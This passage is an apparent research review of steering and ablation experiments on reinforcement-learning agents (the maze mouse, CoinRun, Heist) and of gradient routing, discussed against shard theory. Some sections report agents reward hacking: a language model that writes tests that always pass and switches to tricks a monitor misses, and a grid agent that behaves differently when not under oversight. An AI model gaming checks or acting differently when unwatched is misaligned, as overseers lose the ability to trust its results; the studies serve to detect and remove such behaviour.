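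An edit that changed how strongly the mouse pursues the cheese, without changing where the cheese appears to be, would bear on the dispute more directly. It might, for example, make the mouse fetch cheese near its starting point that it normally ignores. Adding the cheese vector might have done this, but it failed in the 5 by 5 network. All the successful edits that use the cheese signal can be described as hiding cheese or making it seem to be somewhere else.

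The reader also doubted that changing a more capable agent's beliefs would reliably control it. The more complicated an agent's plans, the harder it is to predict what it will do with a false belief, whereas an edit to its values might have a more predictable effect. Turner agreed that this kind of edit was not a practical way to control advanced AI. He said he was more interested in how learned motivations are structured and what that could reveal about training for the ones developers want.

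### What unusual activations can prove

The value of +5.5 is about nine times what real cheese produces in channel 55. The edit's success shows that this one activation can causally affect the mouse's moves. Moving the edited activation also moves the mouse's destination, which general damage to the network would not do. But the edit doesn't show how much the channel matters at normal values. If later layers roughly add up the evidence for cheese from many channels, a channel that normally contributes very little could still dominate the total once a tester multiplies its value by nine.

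Edits within the normal range suggest that channel 55 makes a real but modest contribution. When Grietzer set the whole channel to zero in dozens of mazes, cheese-seeking weakened reliably but only slightly, and he noticed no other change. The resampling tests, which also used values from real mazes, had larger effects, but they changed all eleven channels together.

Failures outside the normal range are hard to interpret too. With 20 times the top-right vector added, the mouse tended to go down and left. But the later layers were then processing values unlike any in training, so this doesn't show that the vector contains an instruction to go that way. Similarly, if the mouse ignores a target marked with +5.5, cheese-seeking computations may still have influence there, because a different value or an edit to more channels might have worked.

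One remedy is to vary the edit gradually. For channel 55, a tester could raise the activation in small steps from −0.2 to 0.6 and then on to 5.5, measuring the probability of the move towards the target at each step. If the probability starts to rise before the activation reaches 0.6 and keeps rising smoothly, the large edit probably exaggerates something the network already does. If the probability doesn't change until the activation reaches 3 or 4, the edit may have created a behaviour that never occurs with real cheese.

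The follow-up study *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* explains that setting an activation to zero can also take it outside its normal range. One channel in the network's last convolutional layer ranges from about 20 to 55, so zeroing it would be a poor test. Channel 121 in the same layer is often close to zero, and high values there push the mouse upwards. The study set this channel to zero in 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where the mouse seldom needs to move up to reach it. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of the mazes, compared with 40% before the edit.

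This edit made the mouse reach the cheese more often, using only values within the range that the network often produces. It worked by weakening a competing influence, and there is no evidence that it strengthened the response to cheese.

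## Checking whether removing one influence leaves the others intact

Zeroing channel 121 sent the mouse to the cheese more often by weakening a competing influence. Conversely, an edit that weakens the attraction to cheese will usually send the mouse to the corner more often, even if it leaves the attraction to the corner unchanged. Counting where the mouse ends up is therefore not enough to tell which influence an edit altered.

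Selectivity is the degree to which an intervention changes one influence and leaves other influences and general ability as they were. It takes three measurements:

1. the drop in the influence that the edit targets
2. the change in each of the other influences, up or down
3. the loss of general ability, which for the mouse would mean getting stuck, doubling back or standing still on the way to any target.

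Two edits' side effects can be compared fairly only if the edits weaken the target influence by about the same amount. An edit that did nothing would have no side effects, while one that wrecked the network would also greatly weaken the target.

### How softmax distorts the comparison

Logits are the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Suppose that at a decision square the logits are 2 for the step towards the cheese, 1 for the step towards the corner and 0 for all other actions together. A tester sets the cheese logit to 0 and changes nothing else. The last row of the table shows a less precise edit that also halves the corner logit.

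| Logits for cheese, corner, other | P(cheese) | P(corner) | P(other) | ln(P(corner) / P(other)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 (no edit) | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.5 |

The first edit leaves the corner's logit at 1 but more than doubles its probability. The probability of the other actions also more than doubles, which could be mistaken for a loss of ability. The clumsier edit weakens corner-seeking, but the corner's probability still rises, so the damage is easy to miss.

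The last column avoids these mistakes. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, which equals the difference between their logits. It stays at 1 when the edit changes only the cheese logit and falls to 0.5 when the edit also weakens the corner. Comparing the corner's raw logit before and after the edit would be unreliable, because adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. For example, an edit that moved the logits from 2, 1, 0 to 3, 2, 1 would double the corner's logit without affecting the mouse's behaviour.

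A tester can also apply the edit in a maze where only one influence is active. If an edit removes only cheese-seeking, it should leave the mouse's moves unchanged in a maze without cheese. An edit that removes corner-seeking is harder to test this way because every maze has a top-right corner.

### How selective the maze edits were

Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese vector cut the median probability of the step toward the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03. Most of the lost probability moved to the step toward the corner, and the probability of other actions, such as standing still or going back to the start, hardly changed.

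This is not quite the clean removal that the softmax example predicts. Suppose the mouse originally goes towards the cheese with probability 0.81, towards the corner with 0.17 and does something else with 0.02. If the edit reduced the cheese probability to 0.03 by lowering only the cheese logit, the corner and the other actions would share the remaining 0.97 in their old ratio of 17 to 2. The corner would get 0.87 and the other actions 0.10, five times as much as before. If the other actions instead stayed at 0.02, the edit must also have raised the corner logit relative to theirs.

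That gain may not be a side effect of the edit. The unedited mouse may also head for the corner more decisively when the maze has no cheese, and an edit that hides the cheese should then have the same result. It is therefore better to compare the edited mouse with the unedited mouse in the same maze with the cheese erased. By this standard, the edit had no visible side effects in the two mazes where the team found that subtraction matched erasure almost exactly. But if the lead of moves toward the corner over other actions depends on whether there is cheese, the two influences don't simply add their separate scores to the logits.

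Peli Grietzer saw no side effects when he zeroed channel 55, but this is weak evidence of selectivity because the edit weakened cheese-seeking only slightly. If the edit lowered the probability of a step toward the cheese from 0.81 to 0.75, a side effect a tenth as large would change some other probability by 0.006, which is too small to see in a plot of arrows.

In a published question about model editing, Turner set thresholds for reducing cheese-seeking without much loss of corner-seeking. The edit cut the probability of a step towards the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03, a 96% reduction, and made the step towards the corner more likely. On these figures, it would meet the 90% threshold but miss the 99% threshold, which would require a probability of about 0.008.

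However, these probabilities describe a single move, not whether the mouse reaches the cheese. A mouse that takes the corner path may turn back later, and one that starts towards the cheese may never arrive. The median also doesn't show much of the variation between mazes. If the edit worked in 51 of 100 mazes and failed completely in the other 49, the median could still be 0.03 while the average fell by only about half. The team's plots show the probability dropping in nearly every maze, so the true reduction is probably much larger, but only complete runs with and without the edit could establish it.

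Passing the test would also be weaker evidence than the threshold suggests, because subtracting the cheese vector is close to swapping in activations from the same maze without cheese. That swap is almost as trivial as the one Turner ruled out in the question.

### Applying both vectors at once

If two influences are separate, a tester should be able to change both at once and get both effects. Turner tried this by subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector, which he had made by opening a path to the corner. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the extreme top right. He described the effects as roughly additive. Mini and colleagues were surprised that the vectors did not interfere, though they claim only that vectors can sometimes be combined this way.

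Turner speculated that if vectors composed cleanly, a developer could add or subtract each one strongly or weakly, or leave it out. With these five settings per vector, ten vectors would give 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, combinations of influences.

The maze result is weak evidence that removing one influence leaves the others intact. Hiding the cheese and strengthening the corner both make the mouse more likely to go to the corner, so there was little reason to expect the two edits to cancel. The receptive fields at this layer are also limited, so the two vectors hardly overlap unless the cheese is close to the corner.

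If the vectors mainly change what the network detects, applying both is like giving it a maze with no cheese and an open path to the corner, which any competent maze-solver should handle. A harder test would use edits that pull the mouse in different directions, such as adding the top-right vector while raising channel 55 at a square in the bottom right. The tester could check whether each edit shifts the log-odds at the decision square by the same amount with and without the other.

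### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have a similar problem when they use brain injuries to work out which abilities depend on separate parts of the brain. They look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs ability A but spares ability B, while damage to another part impairs B but spares A.

If an edit removes cheese-seeking but leaves corner-seeking intact, the two may still share the same parts, with cheese-seeking being more fragile. Suppose both depend on one signal, and cheese-seeking fails when the signal drops below 60% of its normal strength, while corner-seeking continues down to 30%. Cutting the signal to 50% would then remove only cheese-seeking. No cut to that signal could remove only corner-seeking, so finding both results in the same network would rule this explanation out.

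In the maze agent, subtracting the cheese vector suppresses cheese-seeking and leaves corner-seeking in place, but none of the team's edits removed corner-seeking while sparing cheese-seeking. Subtracting the top-right vector, the obvious candidate, had no effect.

Zeroing channel 121 came closer, but it may have weakened the tendency to move upwards rather than the attraction to a place. If so, the mouse should do worse when the cheese is above it. Repeating the edit with the cheese in the top left would help distinguish the two explanations.

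Corner-seeking could be what the mouse does by default when nothing else attracts it, with "up and to the right" built into how the network finds routes. Removing it would then damage navigation in general, and the mouse would have one removable influence on top of a built-in tendency. Corner-seeking could also be a separate influence spread over many channels that nobody has identified. The failed subtraction is consistent with both possibilities.

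### Blinding an agent to one hazard at a time

Three years before the maze project, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues came closer to a double dissociation in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). They edited an agent that played the original version of CoinRun, in which the player must dodge buzzsaws and moving enemies to reach the coin. In the third of the network's five convolutional layers, they looked for activation directions that affected its estimate of success. Several of these directions corresponded to particular objects.

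To blind the agent to an object, they changed the parameters of the next layer so that it ignored the object's direction. If v is the direction and a is the set of channel activations at one position, the next layer in effect receives

a′ = a − (a · v / ‖v‖²) v

With two channels, removing the part of a = (3, 4) that lies along v = (1, 0) gives (0, 4), which leaves the second channel unchanged. Each direction found lay almost entirely in a single channel, so removing it was close to setting that channel to zero.

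They ran the original agent and each edited agent on 10,000 levels and, for each failure, recorded what the agent had hit. The figures are percentages of all levels.

| | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

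Blinding the agent to buzzsaws made it hit them about 34 times as often, and blinding it to enemies moving left made it hit those enemies about 29 times as often. Neither change affected how often it hit the other hazard. This is a double dissociation between the agent's responses to the two hazards. Failures from other causes stayed below one level in a thousand, which is good evidence that the agent's general ability also survived.

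However, the agent blinded to enemies moving left also hit enemies moving right in 97 levels, up from 12 before the edit. Hilton and colleagues point out that enemies can change direction, so some of these may have been moving left when the agent should have reacted. The edit may also have removed part of what the network uses to detect enemies in general.

The more serious limit for shard theory is that these edits changed what the agent could detect. An agent with a single drive to avoid danger, fed by separate detectors for buzzsaws and enemies, would produce the same results. A double dissociation shows that two responses depend on different parts of the network at the edited layer. The responses could still merge in a later layer, and the table doesn't show where.

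### When other components compensate

The buzzsaw edit was also incomplete. For comparison, Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible in the image, and the original agent then failed because of them in 32.20% of levels. By that measure, the edit made the agent only about 40% blind to buzzsaws. Repeating the procedure raised this to about 50%, but they could not go further without affecting the agent's other abilities. They concluded that the network had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Similarly, editing all eleven cheese-tracking channels steered the mouse less effectively than moving the real cheese.

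With redundancy like this, a tester may have to remove most of the components before the behaviour changes. Suppose eleven channels each contribute 0.6 to a total, and the mouse turns towards the cheese whenever the total is at least 3. Removing any one channel lowers the total from 6.6 to 6.0, so a tester who removes each channel separately will see no effect from any of them. The behaviour disappears only when the tester removes seven together, which leaves 2.4.

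Other components can also compensate actively when one is removed. A network might contain a second cheese detector that is inactive while the first is active. If a tester ablates the first, the second turns on during the same run, without further training, and the ablation would then underestimate how much the first normally contributes. Only later layers can compensate this way, because the other channels in the edited layer have already computed their values. Detectors working in parallel would explain the limits on blindness in CoinRun and on steering in the maze, so those results don't require active compensation.

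Compensation can hide the effect of a removal on the other influences as well as on the target. If corner-seeking normally used channel 55 but had a substitute available, it would appear unaffected when the channel was zeroed. A tester can reduce this risk by removing components one at a time and then in increasingly large groups, using random groups of the same size as controls, and by recording whether activations in later layers rise after each removal. If a supposedly separate influence survives the removal of one channel but fails when its likely substitutes are also removed, it was not separate.

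### Training a network to keep influences apart

All these tests look for separate influences in a network after ordinary training. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) instead tried to control where in the network each influence would form. Turner supervised this work too.

During ordinary training, a procedure called backpropagation works out how a small change to each parameter would affect the error on the current examples. These quantities are gradients, and training uses them to adjust the parameters. Gradient routing blocks or reweights some gradients, depending on which example produced them. Its steps are:

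1. Choose a region of the network for a type of behaviour, and label at least some of the training examples that involve it.
2. Run the whole network on each example as usual.
3. When the gradients flow back, multiply them by a mask that depends on the example's label. A mask value of 1 lets a gradient through, and 0 stops it.
4. Update the parameters with what is left.
5. After training, delete the region to remove the behaviour.

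Formally, let L be the error, v an activation, and u each activation that the network computes directly from v. The routed gradient is

∂̃L/∂̃v = Σᵤ α × (∂̃L/∂̃u) × (∂u/∂v)

where α is the mask value for the connection from v to u on the current example. If every α is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. The mask does not affect the output. An activation of 0.7 with a mask of 0 still passes 0.7 to the next layer, but the parameters that produced it learn nothing through that route.

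### The diamond and the ghost

Cloud and colleagues tested the method on an agent in a 5 by 5 grid with two special squares, a diamond and a ghost. An episode ended when the agent reached either square or after 32 steps. They wanted an agent that went to the diamond, but in most episodes the training procedure had no information about which square the agent had reached. Each square was randomly placed under "oversight", and the training procedure received a square's type only if the square was under oversight. The agent could see whether a square was under oversight, so it could learn to behave differently when there was no oversight.

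The network had two experts, one for the diamond square and one for the ghost square, and a gate that set how much weight each received. When the agent reached a diamond under oversight, training updated only the diamond expert and trained the gate to favour it. When the agent reached a ghost under oversight, training did the same for the ghost expert. Episodes without oversight updated the whole network normally. After training, the researchers switched off the ghost expert.

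For comparison, other agents received a reward of −1 for reaching a ghost under oversight and +1 for reaching either square in any other case. These agents learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to go to nearby ghosts otherwise. This is a clear case of an influence that depends on context in line with past reward, but any account of learning would predict it because the reward itself depended on oversight.

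The routed agent did better than the other methods even when each square had only a 1% chance of oversight. At 5%, it did about as well as they did with six times as much oversight. The evaluation used 512 random grids, with a score of +1 for a diamond and −1 for a ghost, discounted for longer routes.

An agent can learn two competing influences through reinforcement learning and still behave sensibly after losing one of them. But the designers had given each influence its own expert and trained the gate to tell them apart. Cloud and colleagues describe the setting as simplistic and warn that the method requires whatever remains after the removal to behave coherently, which is not guaranteed in general.

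### Absorption and its cost

The most useful finding was that labelling some examples could affect which part of the network learned from unlabelled ones. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once the labelled examples have built useful features in the chosen region, those features also help on similar unlabelled examples. The error on these examples is then smaller, so training does less to build the same features in the rest of the network.

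Absorption can also capture more than intended. In one language model, researchers routed only the word "California" to a single activation in several layers. The direction reserved for California also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". Deleting such a region would remove more than the trainer had labelled.

Another of their experiments shows why a drop in performance on the target text is, by itself, weak evidence of selective removal. They routed twenty virology-related words to one region of a 0.7-billion-parameter language model and then deleted the region. The model's error rose by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the immediate effect was not selective. They then retrained the model briefly on web text and afterwards on two virology examples. The remaining increases in error were 0.18 on virology text and 0.03 on web text. The final model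 had lost mainly the intended knowledge, but only after retraining had repaired most of the other damage.

### Later versions of gradient routing

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, made the separation stricter by masking the updates to the parameters themselves. They also switched off the removable region on some of the text the model was meant to keep, so that the model learned to work without it. In a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, removing knowledge of biology this way did less damage to knowledge of other subjects than leaving biology articles out of training. However, the model needed about 6% more computation to learn general knowledge.

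They also checked whether the knowledge was gone by training the edited model on biology again. It needed 92 million words and word fragments of biology text to return to the level of an ordinary model, while a model that had lost its biology through a standard method applied after training needed 13 million. A similar check would be useful for the mouse. If a little retraining restored cheese-seeking after an edit to the parameters, the edit would probably have left most of the mechanism behind that behaviour in place.

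Removing a single region can show only half of a double dissociation. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built four removable modules into a small model of children's stories, one for each of four topics. They scored performance as the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same error. With the module for alien encounters on and the module for deadlines off, the model scored 0.99 on stories about alien encounters, 0.61 on stories about deadlines and 0.94 on the remaining 44 topics. The same separation held whichever module they kept, so each topic could be removed while another stayed.

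A model that had never seen stories about deadlines scored 0.65, because general skill with stories carries over. A successful removal therefore need not bring the score to zero, and the score of 0.61 doesn't show that the removal failed. Roland and colleagues also found that models with subjects removed by their method stayed close to models trained without those subjects as model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

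These two studies concern knowledge. The work closest to shard theory, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), examines behaviour learned from reward. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on arithmetic puzzles that required both a solution and the test that checked it. The model could earn the reward honestly or by cheating, for example by writing a test that always passed. A monitor detected that form of cheating but missed the others.

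The researchers added two new sets of parameters to the model, a "forget" adapter and a "retain" adapter. Training on answers that the monitor flagged updated only the forget adapter, while training on all other answers updated both. Before the researchers deleted the forget adapter, the model used the detectable trick in up to 38% of its answers. Afterwards it almost never cheated in any way, and it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles honestly than it had before this training. When they instead used the monitor to penalise cheating, the model stopped using the detectable trick but used a different one in about 26% of its answers.

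To get this separation, Ward and colleagues also trained the model on other tasks with only the retain adapter switched on. In six toy environments with a much smaller model, leaving out this training reduced performance on the intended task to almost nothing in two and below the starting level in a third. The researchers suggest that training on honest answers, which updates both adapters, may store useful skills in the adapter they later delete.

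### Separation that nobody designed

Gradient routing shows that separable influences are possible, but it doesn't test shard theory's claim that ordinary training produces them. In control runs without routing, Ward and colleagues gave the model the same two adapters, let every answer update both, and deleted one at the end. The model still cheated in about 22% of its answers, so training had not sorted honest and dishonest behaviour into the two adapters. It could still have separated them in some other way, since nothing in ordinary training pushes the network to divide them between the adapters.

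Some evidence suggests that networks separate functions without being made to. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that attention heads, the components that carry information between words in a language model, specialise during ordinary training. Disabling a small subset of them can remove a particular capability. The maze agent's cheese-tracking channels are another example, because nobody designed them to represent the cheese.

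Whether one influence can be removed cleanly may depend on luck. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) analyses a simple model that learns three features, one useful for task A, one useful for task B and one that helps B but interferes with A. Each feature ends up in one of three heads, depending on the random starting parameters. The paper proves that the interfering feature has a head to itself with probability 4/9, or (2/3)², because each of the other two features has a 2/3 chance of ending up in a different head. Deleting the interfering feature's head then nearly eliminates the error on task A and roughly quadruples the error on task B. With probability 5/9, the interfering feature shares a head with at least one of the others, and deleting whole heads cannot separate them.

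If real agents are anything like this, a tester might be able to remove cheese-seeking from one mouse without disturbing its other influences, but not from another mouse with an identical training history, so testing one network would not settle the question. It helps that the cheese vector also worked in thirteen of the fourteen other maze networks, but those trials only tested whether it suppressed cheese-seeking.

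Separating influences after training is also harder than keeping them separate during training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tried to move hazardous knowledge that a trained language model already had into new, removable components. With gradient masking alone, the model still scored 68.4% on a test of that knowledge after the components were removed. Masking keeps new learning out of the original parameters but doesn't erase what they already contain. So even if routing works well during training, it doesn't replace finding out how an existing agent is organised.

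Gradient routing could still help with that by providing a network whose layout is known. A researcher could train a maze agent with cheese-seeking and corner-seeking in separate regions, then ask a tester who doesn't know where they are to find and remove the corner influence using the methods applied to the original mouse. If the tester succeeded, the methods' failure on the original mouse would be evidence that ordinary training had not produced a separate corner influence. Otherwise, that failure would mean little, since the methods can miss a corner influence that is there.

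## Testing an agent whose targets share the same channels

Many of the tests on the mouse relied on the cheese-tracking channels that Mini and colleagues had found. A later master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, supervised by Jonathan Shock, tried similar tests on an agent with four targets and found no channels dedicated to any one target in the layers where the agent seems to choose between them. The author is probably Ben Sturgeon, whose profile on the charitable funding platform Manifund describes a master's project under Shock on the inner workings of reinforcement-learning models. The author wanted to know how a network chooses between targets and does not present the work as a test of shard theory, so its relevance to the theory is an inference.

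### An agent that keeps to its training order

The agent plays Heist, another Procgen game. It collects up to three keys, opens the matching locks and reaches a gem, the only object that earns reward. The order is always blue key, green key, red key, gem.

The network is a smaller version of the mouse's, with five convolutional layers instead of fifteen. It could not learn the game from the usual few hundred fixed levels, so it trained on an unlimited supply instead. After about 800 million steps, it earned an average reward of 9.99 out of 10.

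When the author removed the locks, the agent could have walked straight to the gem, but it still went to the blue key first about 93% of the time. Like the mouse's trips to the corner, this habit worked in the training levels and persisted where it no longer helped.

### The same channels at different strengths

To see how the network represents each target, the author placed the agent at the base of a T-shaped maze with a target at the end of one arm. The agent walked through the maze once, and for every step the author made four images that differed only in the target, ran the network on each and averaged each channel's activations over all positions. This gave four curves per channel, one for each target.

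The curves rose and fell together but at different heights. Their average correlation was 0.956 in a layer labelled conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a, which comes just before the fully connected layers. Correlation ignores a constant gap, so if a channel averages −5, −4 and −3 on three steps with the blue key, and −3, −2 and −1 with the green key, the correlation is exactly 1. The author concluded that the network uses the same channels for every target and distinguishes them by how strongly the channels are active.

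The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the four images share the same walls and agent position. A channel that ignored the target would also have a correlation of 1. The steady gaps between the curves are more informative.

Even these gaps might reflect either the target or the stage of the game. In training, a red key with no blue or green key in sight usually meant that the agent had already collected the other two, so swapping the target in the T-shaped maze also changes how far the game seems to have progressed. Telling which of the two a channel's level represents would require an agent trained with the keys in random order.

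The network does have separate detectors in its first layer, where five channels each identified blue keys with more than 90% accuracy, five did so for red keys and three for the gem. Disabling the blue-key detectors might blind the agent to blue keys, much as Hilton and colleagues blinded theirs to buzzsaws, but it would not show whether later layers contain a separate influence towards blue keys.

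Probes suggested that the network settles on a target before a direction. Between conv3a and the second fully connected layer, their accuracy in identifying the current target fell from 99.3% to 76.8%, while their accuracy for the direction of movement rose from 63.6% to 67.3%. That rise is small, and direction accuracy dipped to 51.7% in between, so the evidence for two distinct stages is modest. At the third fully connected layer, both kinds of probe were close to chance. The author attributes this to compression into the final outputs, but the agent still has to choose a direction, so the direction probe may have failed there.

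### Adding one number to a whole layer

The author next built a maze with no locks and four arms, each holding a different target, and shuffled the targets between trials. Steering vectors like those used on the mouse mostly failed to redirect this agent. Adding the same number, or offset, to every activation in a layer was a cruder edit but worked much better.

| Layer | Offset | Target reached first | Share of trials |
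|---|---|---|---|
| conv4a | 0 | Blue key | 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key | 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key | 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key | 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem | 12.2% |

The gem was the hardest target to steer the agent to by editing conv4a. No offset in that layer sent the agent to the gem in more than about 3% of trials. Editing the first layer instead raised this to 50%. At extreme offsets, the agent more often failed to collect anything, but it generally still navigated well.

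This edit adds a constant offset, which, unlike the cheese vector, contains no information about where anything is. It sent the agent to the green key whichever arm the key was in. It therefore comes closer than the edits to the mouse's cheese signal to changing what an agent pursues without changing where its targets appear to be.

The effect was also large. The original agent reached the green key first in at most 7% of trials, and the edited agent reached the blue key first in at most 6%, so the log-odds of green over blue rose by at least 5.3. The effect on the other two influences is unclear, because the red key and the gem together account for so few trials that their ratio would be very noisy.

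The author found these values by sweeping through many offsets, and could not predict which value would lead to which target. The best result in a sweep tends to look better than it would if repeated, so testing the chosen offsets in new mazes would give a fairer estimate.

### Marking the places still to visit

The author's explanation came from following the activations through whole games, where they rose sharply each time the agent collected something. In conv4a, strongly negative activations lay along the unvisited parts of the maze, and they rose to nearly zero around each target once the agent collected it. The thesis calls this spatial gating. The average for channel 18 went from −12.6 at the start of a game to −0.8 near the end.

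On this account, adding a positive number makes the activations resemble those of a later stage, so the agent behaves as if it had already collected the blue key. The edit would then be more like giving the agent a false belief about its progress than a new preference for green, and the dispute over channel 55 in the mouse would arise again.

A simple model shows where the explanation falls short. Suppose one shared channel averages −12 when the blue key is next, −8 for green, −4 for red and 0 for the gem, and later layers choose the target whose usual level is closest. Adding 4 at the start of a game gives −8, so the agent goes to the green key. Adding 8 should send it to the red key, and subtracting 6 should leave it heading for blue. In the real conv4a, however, a negative offset sent the agent to the red key. The author suggests that the signal may somehow wrap around, but is unsure.

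Clamping, which means holding activations at a fixed value, tested the explanation more directly. The author set the activations to zero in three regions of the four-armed maze without changing the walls or paths. In every trial, the agent went to the unclamped region. When the author shuffled the targets, the agent still avoided the clamped regions, whatever they contained. Clamping 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this result every time, and leaving out one of them could lower the success rate by up to 25%.

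The thesis describes the negative activations both as suppressing future targets and as marking areas worth visiting. The clamping results favour the second description. If negative values suppressed a target, setting them to zero should have made its region more attractive, but the agent stayed away from it.

These channels are often zero, so clamping them to zero gives better evidence than an edit far outside their normal range. But clamping also erases anything else the channels represent in that region, including the presence of a target. The agent might avoid the region because the network no longer represents anything there, which is how subtracting the cheese vector seems to work. One arm of the experiment could raise the activations only partway to zero and use a probe to check that the network still represents the target. This would help distinguish a change in priority from a loss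 of information.

### Looking for hidden features with sparse autoencoders

A network can represent several targets separately even when the same channel responds to all of them. Networks can store more features than they have channels by giving each feature its own combination of channels, an arrangement called superposition. Suppose the blue key produces activations of (1, 1) in two channels and the green key produces (1, −1). Both channels respond to both keys, but the activations point in different directions, so a tester could remove one direction without removing the other.

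A sparse autoencoder is a small network that searches for such directions. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the method for this purpose, according to the short history in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026). It turns a set of activations into a longer list of features, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, gives a common form:

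z = ReLU(W₁(h − b₁) + b₂)

ĥ = W₂z + b₁

Here h is the original activations, z the features and ĥ the reconstruction. Training sets the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. That study keeps only the 64 largest of 2,048 features for each input. Another way to keep the list sparse is to penalise the total size of the features, so that training minimises

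‖ĥ − h‖² + β × (sum of the features)

where a larger β makes the list sparser.

The Heist study used such a penalty and four times as many features as channels, so 128 for the 32 channels of conv4a. If the network had mixed separate signals for the four targets, the autoencoder should have given each target its own feature. Instead, its features changed level between stages of the game, as the channels did. The study also raised single features at one place in a maze with all four targets. Many a feature could draw the agent to several different targets, depending on how high it was raised.

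This fits the idea that strength distinguishes the targets. If the blue key produces (1, 1) and the green key (2, 2), both lie in the same direction, and one feature with a value of 1 or 2 can represent them. Removing that direction would remove the signal for both keys.

The autoencoders rebuilt the activations almost perfectly. When their reconstructions replaced the original activations, the agent performed at 99.6% of its original level for conv4a and 102% for conv3a. The author trained five autoencoders per layer to check that the result was not due to chance. But good reconstruction alone doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the network's natural units. With 128 features, it could copy all 32 channels exactly by using one feature for each channel's positive values and another for its negative values. The number of features active at each position would help show whether it did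 more than copy the channels.

Work on language models gives further reason for caution. *SAEBench*, a 2025 benchmark that compared more than 200 sparse autoencoders on eight measures, found that gains on the usual proxy measures do not reliably predict practical usefulness. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 overview, *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, reports that teams mapping the same model got different features, and that features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague.

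A more demanding search would tie the features to behaviour. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for another game-playing agent by also training the features to predict the agent's action scores. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders* compares features with behavioural events identified without the autoencoder. In Heist, picking up a key would be a natural event to use. If neither approach found a feature for each target, the case for a shared representation would be stronger.

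### What sharing means for ablation

In the simple model with one shared channel, the agent pursues four targets in four contexts, so its behaviour shows four distinct influences. Setting the channel to zero would send the agent to the gem at every stage, rather than removing only its attraction to the blue key. A tester who ablated the channels one at a time would find none that stopped only blue-seeking, and might wrongly conclude that the agent had no distinct blue-seeking influence.

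Shared channels may also explain why no edit removed only the mouse's corner influence. Gradual edits like those suggested for channel 55 would suit a network with shared channels better than ablation, provided the tester records every target the agent reaches. Following the activations through complete games also helps, since doing so revealed the gating pattern.

The separation may also lie in the parameters that respond to a shared signal. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* looked for goals in an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft with many different rewards. Steering the agent through its goal representations had little success, but small sets of parameters determined which rewards it pursued.

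Shard theory allows targets to share channels because its definition of a shard does not require separate ones, which makes the theory harder to refute by ablation. A single routine for reaching "the next target", with a changeable setting for which target that is, would also explain the Heist results. The same reward for reaching the gem reinforced all four steps, so on Pope and Turner's account they might be subshards of one shard. Turner expected that testers could manipulate subshards separately, and the Heist agent only partly supports this. One could train the agent further with a penalty for collecting the green key and see whether its attraction to the red key also weakened.

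The evidence also doesn't yet show that agents with one rewarded target develop dedicated channels while agents with several share them. The Heist network has fewer layers and fewer spare channels than the mouse's network, so its channels may be shared because it is small. Taufeeque and colleagues report a different arrangement in Sokoban, where the agent has several boxes to place but its network has channels dedicated to box movements. Training the full-size network on Heist and the smaller one on the cheese mazes would show whether size or the number of targets matters more.

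Most of the Heist results come from one saved version of one network. The gating pattern also appeared in versions saved at other points in training, but the roles of individual channels changed, so a list of important channels may hold for only part of a training run. Most of the successful edits to single channels and features also needed values above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, so, like the +5.5 edit to the mouse's channel 55, they may not reflect how the agent chooses its targets in an ordinary game. Adding 4.8 to channel 18 early in a game leaves its average at about −7.8, which it also reaches without the edit, but the same addition could be extreme for a channel that varies less.

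## Ruling out a single goal or a single ranking of outcomes

Someone could accept every result about the mouse and still expect capable agents to have a single goal. On this view, the mouse's trips to the corner are errors that remain because training has only partly made it a cheese-seeker. Better training would remove them, and people could then predict the agent's behaviour from its goal alone.

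A single ranking of outcomes is harder to rule out than a single goal, because a planner with a single ranking can value both cheese and corners. To rule one out, a tester has to offer the agent the same outcomes in different contexts and show that its choice changes in ways that effort and delay cannot explain.

### Would a better mouse only seek cheese?

A reader made the case for a single goal in 2023, in comments on Grietzer and Turner's statistical follow-up. The mouse found the cheese in only about 70% of the test mazes, and the reader thought the effects of distance mattered only because the mouse failed so often. An agent that nearly always found the cheese would have almost no failures that distance could help predict. The reader expected a goal-based model to become simpler and more accurate than shard theory as agents improved, by the time they reached human-level ability.

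Turner replied that the network was not weak. It found the cheese in nearly every training maze, and a version with a quarter as many channels in each layer learned to do the same. Ulisse Mini had also retrained networks of the same design and seen similar behaviour. The reader then attributed more of the problem to the simplicity of the training task.

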